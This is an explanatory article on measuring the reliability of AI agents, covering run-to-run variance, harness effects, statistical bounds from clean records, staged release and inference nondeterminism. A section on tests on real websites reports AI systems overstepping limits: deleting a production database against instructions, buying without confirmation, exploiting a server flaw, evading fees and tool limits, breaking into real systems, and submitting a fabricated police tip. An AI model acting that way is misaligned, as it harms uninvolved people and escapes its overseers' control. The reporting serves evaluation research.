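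Each task came with a specialised scientific model, such as one for predicting how RNA folds. On three tasks the specialised model was better than the agent's own language model, so the agent had to find it and write code to run it. The score measured how much of the gap between the two models the agent closed. On the astronomy task the specialised model was worse at the questions than the agent's own model, so an agent that relied on it would do worse.

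Rerunning the agent often changed whether it finished, and changed its score when it did. Among genuine attempts on the three tasks with a useful specialised model, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

Wiedmann and colleagues based their advice to run each configuration about five times on this split. The reliability of averaged scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between configurations. If a single run has an intraclass correlation of *r*, the average of *n* runs has a reliability of *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.461, five runs give a reliability of 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8.

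The advice does not automatically apply to other tasks. Among genuine attempts, the number of runs needed was 4.1 on a task about DNA and 7.4 on RNA folding. It was 54 on the astronomy questions, because nearly every run relied on the same weak specialised model and the configurations hardly differed. Including finished runs that made no genuine attempt raises the number needed from 4.7 to 6.2. The calculation leaves out the 19% of runs that ran out of time, since they had no score.

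Five runs are also better for ranking many configurations than for measuring one. On the DNA and RNA tasks, the margin of error around a single configuration's average was about 13% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialised model's, but on a task about galaxies it was 92%.

### The same agent with 0 and 19 points out of 28

Long tasks can produce even larger swings. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work that spans several business programs, such as approving an expense claim in one and recording the payment in another. It restored the programs to the same starting state before every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task about staff grievances three times and scored 0, 6 and 19 points out of 28. On an expense claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% every time.

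Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to small early choices. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish. They chose these cases to illustrate the problem, and the average effect was smaller. Across four models, counting only the best of three runs raised the overall score by about 8 points.

They also use the multiplication behind pass^k to explain why agents rarely completed a whole task. If a task has 12 checks and the agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, it has only a 54% chance of passing them all. This assumes the checks are independent, which they often aren't. In another task, one wrongly created customer record made four later checks fail. When failures cluster like this, the multiplication underestimates the chance of a perfect run.

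### The score belongs to the model and its harness

A success rate can only be estimated for a particular agent, and the model is only part of that agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, agents play puzzle games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special test setup.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, compares an earlier version of the model's scores with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The other harness, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The earlier model scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness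 and 99.9% with the adapted one. With the adapted harness, it scored above 96% at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A team that writes its own harness can't assume that either score applies to its agent. Wiedmann and colleagues found a similar effect from the information in the prompt. On all three tasks that had a useful specialised model, this information changed the score more than the size of the model did.

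### Repetition costs money

The obvious objection is that few testers can afford so many runs. ARC Prize reports costs of $17,000 to $50,000 for each combination of harness and reasoning effort. Five repetitions of the cheapest would cost about $87,000. Customer service tasks are much cheaper. In 2024, one run of a *τ-bench* retail task cost 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so running all 115 tasks eight times would have cost about $560.

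Testers can also estimate an average more precisely from the same number of runs by using more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when every run uses a new task. In their example of 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each.

But the calculation leaves out the work of creating new tasks. Only 45% of the candidate tasks for *SaaS-Bench* survived expert review, many after two or three rounds of revision. Running each task once also can't show whether an agent performs consistently. A team that wants to measure both average performance and consistency could run most of its tasks once and repeat a random selection.

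Cutting runs to save money can also make a test useless. A single run of 115 tasks will probably miss an improvement of 5 points. Miller suggests calculating the smallest detectable difference in advance and using it to decide whether the test is worth running.

### A precise number can measure the wrong thing

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a faulty grader. Suppose an agent does 70% of its tasks correctly, and the grader passes every correct result and a fifth of the wrong ones. The measured success rate would be about 76%. With 10,000 tasks, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point, so the range would exclude the true rate of 70%.

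Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs by hand and traced four of them to mistakes in the simulated customer's instructions. If the agent would otherwise have passed all four, its score of 65% was 3.5 points too low. Chance was a larger source of error, with a margin of almost 9 points on 115 tasks. With 1,000 tasks that margin would have been about 3 points, but faulty instructions at the same rate would still have lowered the score by 3.5 points.

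Miller's margins also depend on the tasks being a random sample of the work that matters. Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks themselves, so at best the margin accounts for variation among the tasks they might have written, but not for how those tasks differ from what a real shop's customers ask for.

Reliability engineers, who study how often and how badly machines fail, raise a related objection. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability, not reliability. They say anyone who claims a system is reliable should define failure, state the operating conditions and provide evidence from the exact configuration in use. They count unauthorised actions and policy breaches as failures, even when the final result is correct.

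Pan and colleagues still see a use for statistics. They recommend reporting how often all *k* runs succeed (pass^k) and recording how severe each failure is. An ordinary pass rate counts omitting a tracking number the same as sending a refund to a stranger. An engineer would ask the shop for a narrower claim, such as that the agent, with its current model, instructions and tools, sends money to the wrong person in fewer than one in 10,000 returns. A benchmark average can't support that claim, however small its margin of error.

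## The view that only real use can show reliability

A benchmark provides far too little evidence to show that an agent sends money to the wrong person in fewer than one in 10,000 returns. A third group of testers argues that the evidence has to come from real use. Engineers who work on aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people made a similar argument long before language models existed.

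Software doesn't wear out, but it still fails at unpredictable times because the inputs that expose its faults arrive unpredictably. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

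Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the frequent ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system for which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. They conclude that even if engineers achieved the reliability that aviation demands, they would not know it "until the product proved itself after a very great deal of operational use".

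Some products have built up a record of reliability in real use. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the refund agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, testers look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

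(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
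|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A team that has watched its agent succeed 20 times in a row therefore can't rule out that it fails one customer in eight. To support its claim, the shop needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the exact formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same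 fleet.

The shop's target is much easier to reach. A *τ-bench* retail run cost 61 cents in 2024, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $18,000, and the shop could do many of them at once. Checking the results might cost more. A person who spent five minutes on each trajectory would need 2,500 hours. A program could check the final databases in moments, though less thoroughly.

Even a clean record of that size gives limited assurance about future runs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer has no other reason to trust a system, a period without failures implies only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of them. By the same reasoning, a shop with 30,000 clean runs and no other evidence should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000.

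### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that runs are independent and resemble real work, and that the agent stays the same. A test can easily violate all three assumptions.

If the shop spread its 30,000 runs over the 115 retail tasks in *τ-bench*, it would run each task about 260 times. Even if every run succeeded, the results might be little better evidence about other tasks than 115 successful runs, which can only rule out failure rates above about 2.6%.

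Using 30,000 different tasks would solve that problem only if the tasks resembled real requests. Suppose one customer in 1,000 returns a present that somebody else bought, and the agent always refunds the wrong person. The agent would then pay the wrong person at least ten times as often as the shop claims, but it could still pass every test if no tester thought of presents.

The best reason to prefer evidence from real use is that it includes cases nobody thought to test. Among 30,000 real returns, about 30 would involve presents. The shop would not need to know which requests were difficult, because customers would send them in the proportions found in real use. But returns from June might include few presents, and the agent could start failing in January, when customers return more of them.

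The shop also can't rely on another company's record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability estimate from one setting to another.

Evidence from real use also takes a long time to collect. A shop that handles 100 returns a day needs 300 days to collect 30,000, and its agent will probably change in that time. The provider might update the model, and the shop will want to edit its instructions. Pan, Hong and Xie, the reliability engineers, write that evidence expires when the model, the documents it consults or its tools change, so the affected parts need new tests. Repeating a prepared test might take a day, but collecting another 30,000 returns would take another 300 days.

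### What real use contains that tests lack

In real use, the data keep changing. A delivery company renames a status, or a supplier starts writing dates in a different order. Testers can imitate some of these changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes rerunning the same tasks with reordered fields, changed date formats and renamed tool parameters, then dividing the agent's success rate under these changes by its success rate under normal conditions. It proposes the same comparison for tools that time out or return errors. These tests can reveal a fragile agent before customers use it, but they include only the changes that testers thought to make.

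Real users are harder to imitate, and language models play them poorly. A shop can have people play the customers, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* did, before it releases an agent, but it can't easily reproduce real customers' motives. Someone playing a customer has nothing to return and no money to lose, so they have little reason to argue, lie about the condition of the goods or give up in annoyance.

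An agent in production may also have wider permissions than it had in tests. In July 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, which provides tools for building software, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list this alongside two other failures, in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation and a chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses illegal advice. They say that all three systems had been judged capable in internal assessments.

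In the Replit case, the assistant had been instructed not to delete the database but still had permission to do so. If it had been working on a copy instead of the production database, the same mistake would have done little damage. The case therefore supports restricting permissions at least as much as it supports testing in production.

One deletion also can't show how often such assistants delete databases. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend using incident reports to classify the causes of failure but not to calculate failure rates, because the reports rarely include the number of tasks the system completed without trouble. One deletion in 100 sessions would suggest a much higher rate than one in 100 million.

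### How companies test the agents they use

Many companies already rely on real use. From April to November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). All the teams had agents serving real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilots.

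Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark. They relied on feedback from users, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they checked their agent's work, 74% used people, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because so few people answered.

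These companies also limited what their agents could do on their own. About two-thirds of the agents in the survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and almost half took fewer than five. One team's agent investigated faults in a live service but could only write reports for engineers. Other teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and checked the results before applying the changes. Just over half of the agents mainly served the company's own employees, who could spot mistakes more easily and suffered less from them.

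New models caused trouble for some teams because their prompts and tests had developed around the behaviour of a particular model. A newer model could break the agent even if it was more capable, so some teams kept running old models alongside new ones.

The study shows what companies do, but not whether those practices work. It did not compare the failure rates of teams with and without benchmarks. It also looked for agents that had reached users, so it provides little evidence about projects that failed before release. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the survey probably reached people in the researchers' professional networks.

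Not all the teams without benchmarks rejected them on principle. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where experts needed months to collect and label examples. Another team adapted its agent so heavily for each client that no single set of tasks would have suited them all.

### Prepared tests or live experiments

Product teams in 2025 were divided over whether building a set of tests was worth the effort. Supporters of live experiments argue that they measure what the company cares about. A shop, for example, can count how many customers complain, contact staff or return to buy something else. It doesn't have to write an answer key or guess what customers will ask, and it avoids spending months on tests that the next product change might make obsolete.

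Prepared tests are useful because they find failures before customers do. Testers can also include many examples of a rare but dangerous request, such as a thief asking for a refund on somebody else's order, instead of waiting for real ones to arrive during a live experiment.

Live experiments also need many customers. Suppose the old version of the agent gets 1% of returns wrong and the new one gets 1.5% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need about 7,750 returns for each version. At 100 returns a day, the experiment would take about five months. In a prepared test, the shop could reduce that number by giving both versions the same tasks, but in a live experiment each customer uses only one version.

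Rare failures require impractically large samples. If the new version doubled the rate of payments to the wrong person from one to two in 10,000, the shop would need about 235,000 returns for each version to detect the change. At 100 returns a day in total, that would take almost 13 years, and the new version would have paid the wrong person about 47 times. A company with a million users a day could finish within a day, but most companies have far fewer.

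Live experiments are therefore best for common outcomes that a company can observe quickly, such as whether customers finish the conversation. They are a poor way to find out whether a small shop's agent occasionally does something terrible.

The five teams with benchmarks in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues combined the two approaches. Four of them built their tests from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in several industries started with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collected conversations with users, and had experts review new examples before adding them. They learned from real use what to test, and used the growing set of tests to check each new version before release.

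### Failures that nobody notices

Evidence from real use also depends on somebody noticing the failures. Customers who receive too little money will probably complain, but customers who receive too much may keep quiet. The shop could count complaints for a year and conclude that its agent never overpays, even if it sometimes does.

The shop can adjust the 3/*n* bound for failures it doesn't notice. If it notices only a fifth of wrong payments, 30,000 returns with no known failure give about the same bound as 6,000 that it has checked properly. The agent could still be paying the wrong person once in 2,000 returns. To make this adjustment, the shop needs to know what share of wrong payments it notices, which it can estimate by thoroughly checking a random sample of returns.

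Some consequences take a long time to appear. One team interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues had an agent that helped clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. By then, the agent might have repeated a mistake many times.

A company can miss failures even when it has the full trajectories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 trajectories from cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet. The search, which relied on an AI agent, found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it missed a set of trajectories. Anthropic came across them in August 2026 and found a fourth incident, from January.

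Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million trajectories. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. Few companies could afford a search on that scale, and the records came from Anthropic's own tests and training. A shop's monitoring may show what its agent did but not what happened to the customer afterwards.

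### Releasing an agent without exposing everyone

People who favour evidence from real use usually propose limiting who gets an untested agent at first. In a staged release, a common precaution, the shop starts with its own employees, then lets the agent handle a small share of customers, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

A staged release limits the damage but slows the collection of evidence. If the shop gives the agent 10% of its 100 daily returns, the agent will take more than eight years to handle 30,000. In practice, the shop will expand the release much earlier, when it has ruled out only frequent failures. After 300 returns without an error, the agent could still be getting one in 100 wrong. Employees are also unusual customers, because they know the shop's policies and have less reason to cheat.

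Shadow running tests the agent on real requests without exposing customers to its actions. Staff handle the requests as usual, while the harness records what the agent would have done without carrying it out. The shop can then compare the refund the agent would have made with the one staff made. This works well for single decisions but badly for conversations, because the customer is replying to a member of staff, and nobody knows how they would have answered if the agent had asked a different question.

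With human approval, the agent talks to the customer and proposes a refund, but a person has to approve it before any money moves. The shop can test the agent on real requests and conversations while checking all the outcomes that matter most. It can count each rejected refund as a failure without harming the customer. If each check takes one minute, 30,000 returns need 500 hours of staff time.

Human review doesn't catch every error. If the agent proposes a wrong payment once in 1,000 returns and reviewers catch nine out of ten, one wrong payment per 10,000 returns still gets through. Reviewers may catch fewer than that, because a return that confuses the agent may also confuse them. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly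 because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of correct refunds in a row.

The safety engineers drew more cautious conclusions from their calculations than that companies should release a system and see what happens. Kalra and Paddock call for new ways to demonstrate safety besides test-driving, and for rules that can adapt as the technology develops. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on software being extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants had to have separate safety mechanisms as well. The shop could similarly block any refund to an account that did not pay for the order. An ordinary program can enforce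 that rule on every return, and the shop can test the program with ordinary assertions.

### Tests on real websites

Testers can make a test more realistic by connecting it to real systems, but the people who run those systems may then bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

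In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending information to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the website did not contain a description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

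The model sent the tip on July 18. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The harm was small partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

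The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble when it gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

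In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude was connected to the internet by mistake. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the systems it broke into were real.

These cases support part of the argument for real use, because a closed copy of the web might never have contained a page about a murder with a form for sending in tips. But the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in a test. A shop that tests its refund agent on real orders can at least warn its customers, limit the amounts and reverse a mistaken payment, while a tester who sends an agent to random websites can do none of this for the people affected.

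## Where the variation between runs comes from, and whether removing it would help

Two runs of an agent on real websites can differ because a site changed between them. Runs also differ in closed tests where the task, tools and data stay the same. Part of this variation comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random, and part from rounding errors that depend on how busy the provider's server is. Tools and simulated users can also respond differently from run to run, and limits on time and memory can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Engineers can now remove the rounding differences with a modest slowdown, but they disagree about whether to make agents repeatable.

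### Random choice of tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the refund agent has begun a message with "I'll", and the model gives "look" a probability of 60%, "check" 30% and "ask" 10%. The agent will then continue with "look" in about six runs out of ten.

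A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, they become 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, "look".

The model calculates each token from all the text so far, so one different choice can change everything after it. If two runs had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each point, they would have less than a 1% chance of still matching after 500 tokens.

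Many of these differences are harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured them using simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, that always gave the same reply to the same call. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details of each call differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

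When a model used a very consistent sequence of tools across its runs of a task, 90% of those runs were correct, compared with 61% when the sequence was less consistent. Variation in the details had no clear link with failure. A team could use an erratic sequence as a warning sign without an answer key. But the link doesn't show that erratic sequences cause failures, because a difficult or vague task could produce both. An agent can also make the same mistake every time, so a consistent sequence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

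Testers often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but some newer models don't allow this. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Even when the setting works, the output still varies.

### Arithmetic that changes with server load

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of digits, so they round after every addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

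A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers when it adds the same numbers in a different order. If it adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. The other two fours disappear in the same way, so the answer is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1230 and 8, and rounds their sum, 1238, to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

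Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics processor finish their work is not the main cause of varying output. This had been a common explanation because running a model involves a huge number of long sums, and the parts' finishing order was thought to change the order of the additions. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, it got exactly the same result every time.

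The order depends instead on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Providers combine many customers' requests because this is much faster than handling them one by one. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the size of the batch changes a sum. A chip has two processing units and must add up rows of four numbers. With only one row, it splits the row between the units, and each adds a pair. With four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. If the row is 1230, 4, 4 and 4, the three-digit computer gets 1240 when the request is alone and 1230 when the same request arrives with three others.

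Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a model completing a sentence about a recipe, with a probability of 50.0% for "eggs" and 49.9% for "butter". A rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely token. Software set to temperature zero will then pick it, and the rest of the text will depend on that choice.

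Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Different wording often leads to the same conclusion. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, also at temperature zero. The load changed the text of one model's answers on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33. For the other model, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's accuracy varied by at most about 0.3 percentage points across the three levels. But each problem needed only one reply, whereas an agent may need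 dozens to finish a task, and each reply affects what it does next.

### The KTH study of 60,000 coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the combined effect on agents. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change solved the problem.

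The experiment covered three open models released in 2025: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 runs in total.

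The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a useless change could easily have reported an improvement of 3 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in scores for any of the six combinations of model and harness. The standard deviation of the ten scores, a measure of their spread, was between 0.7 and 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and between 1.0 and 1.8 at zero. Temperature zero therefore doesn't make scores repeatable, but ten scores give too rough an estimate of the spread to show that it makes them less stable.

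Runs of the same task diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, half of the pairs of runs that diverged had done so by the fifth token at temperature 1, and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one task at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a program divides lists into pages. Two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

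Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to that small difference in wording. The case shows that runs can diverge over something trivial, but these runs also had many later chances to go right or wrong. The researchers expect runs to vary more on longer tasks for the same reason, but did not test this.

They also calculated how often an agent solved a task in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and in all five (pass^5). These are the figures for two of the agents at their recommended temperatures:

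| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview could solve more than half of the tasks in five attempts, but it solved fewer than a sixth of them on all five. Devstral-2 was more consistent, though it still failed at least once on about a third of the tasks it could solve in five attempts. The largest gain from repeated attempts, 24.9 points, came from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where in theory every attempt should have been the same.

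Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point difference between two agents on these 500 tasks, assuming a typical spread in scores between runs. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 36 runs per agent.

All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current agents succeed. More recent models' scores still vary between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6 over three complete reruns. Part of this variation comes from the grader, which is itself a language model. When it graded the same trajectories three times, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6.

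The total score can also stay steady between runs while the results on many individual tasks change, because new successes cancel out new failures. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulation software, describes a case where the total score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points but the results on 59% of the questions changed between reruns.

### Tools, websites and users that respond differently

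An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If a search takes too long or returns its results in a different order, the model receives different text and may act differently. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that prepares computers to run a given piece of software. In three trials at temperature zero, the agent succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks. The paper lists slow networks, varying replies from online services and variation in the model's output as possible causes, but it doesn't separate their effects.

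Live web searches add further variation. *UniACE* (2026) examined individual runs and found outdated summaries in search results, an authoritative website that blocked automated visitors, and rankings that no longer matched the path in its reference solution. An agent could pass such a test one month and fail it the next, even if its model behaved the same way.

Testers can prevent much of this by simulating the environment. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark in which information can expire before the agent uses it, uses a simulated clock and fixes every random element outside the model. With the model at temperature zero, 25 of its 33 tasks gave essentially the same result in all three runs. Most of the remaining variation came from the other eight, where small differences in the agent's strategy mattered because time limits were strict or the number of requests was capped.

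Simulated customers are harder to control, because the language model that plays the customer also varies. *UserProxyBench* used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and changed only the model playing the customer. Across seven simulated customers, the agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%, and its score on retail tasks ranged from 59% to 89%. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. A shop that replaces its simulated customer with a newer model could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in its agent.

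The effect doesn't always appear in the score. The simulated customers' most common fault was to give information before the agent asked for it, which hardly changed how often the agent succeeded. But in successful runs with such customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so the test was slightly easier than intended.

### Limits on time, memory and computing power

Coding agents install software and run programs and tests, all of which need memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much these resources affect scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, under each of six resource limits. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

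The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic enforced these amounts as strict maximums, 5.8% of runs failed because of the test system, often when a brief rise in memory use made it stop the run. The share fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources made the test more stable without clearly raising the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With more than that, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before. Its score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the calculation from scratch and needed far less memory.

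Neither approach is wrong, so the memory limit partly determines which skill the test measures. Its effect also depends on the task. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

When a test has a time limit, a slow server can cause a run to fail. Anthropic noticed that scores rose and fell with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it, but it did not measure this effect. It advises running a test at several times and on several days, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points on coding benchmarks unless both agents had the same resources.

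Sometimes the environment doesn't work at all. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

### What it costs to make a model's output identical

To remedy the rounding problem, Thinking Machines Lab made the model add each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. It rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. One of these, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens. Fast software splits this work into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the chip is. The rewritten version uses a fixed piece size, with any remainder in the last piece, so it would always split 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

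The changes also made the model slower, because the chip could no longer divide the work in the fastest way. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

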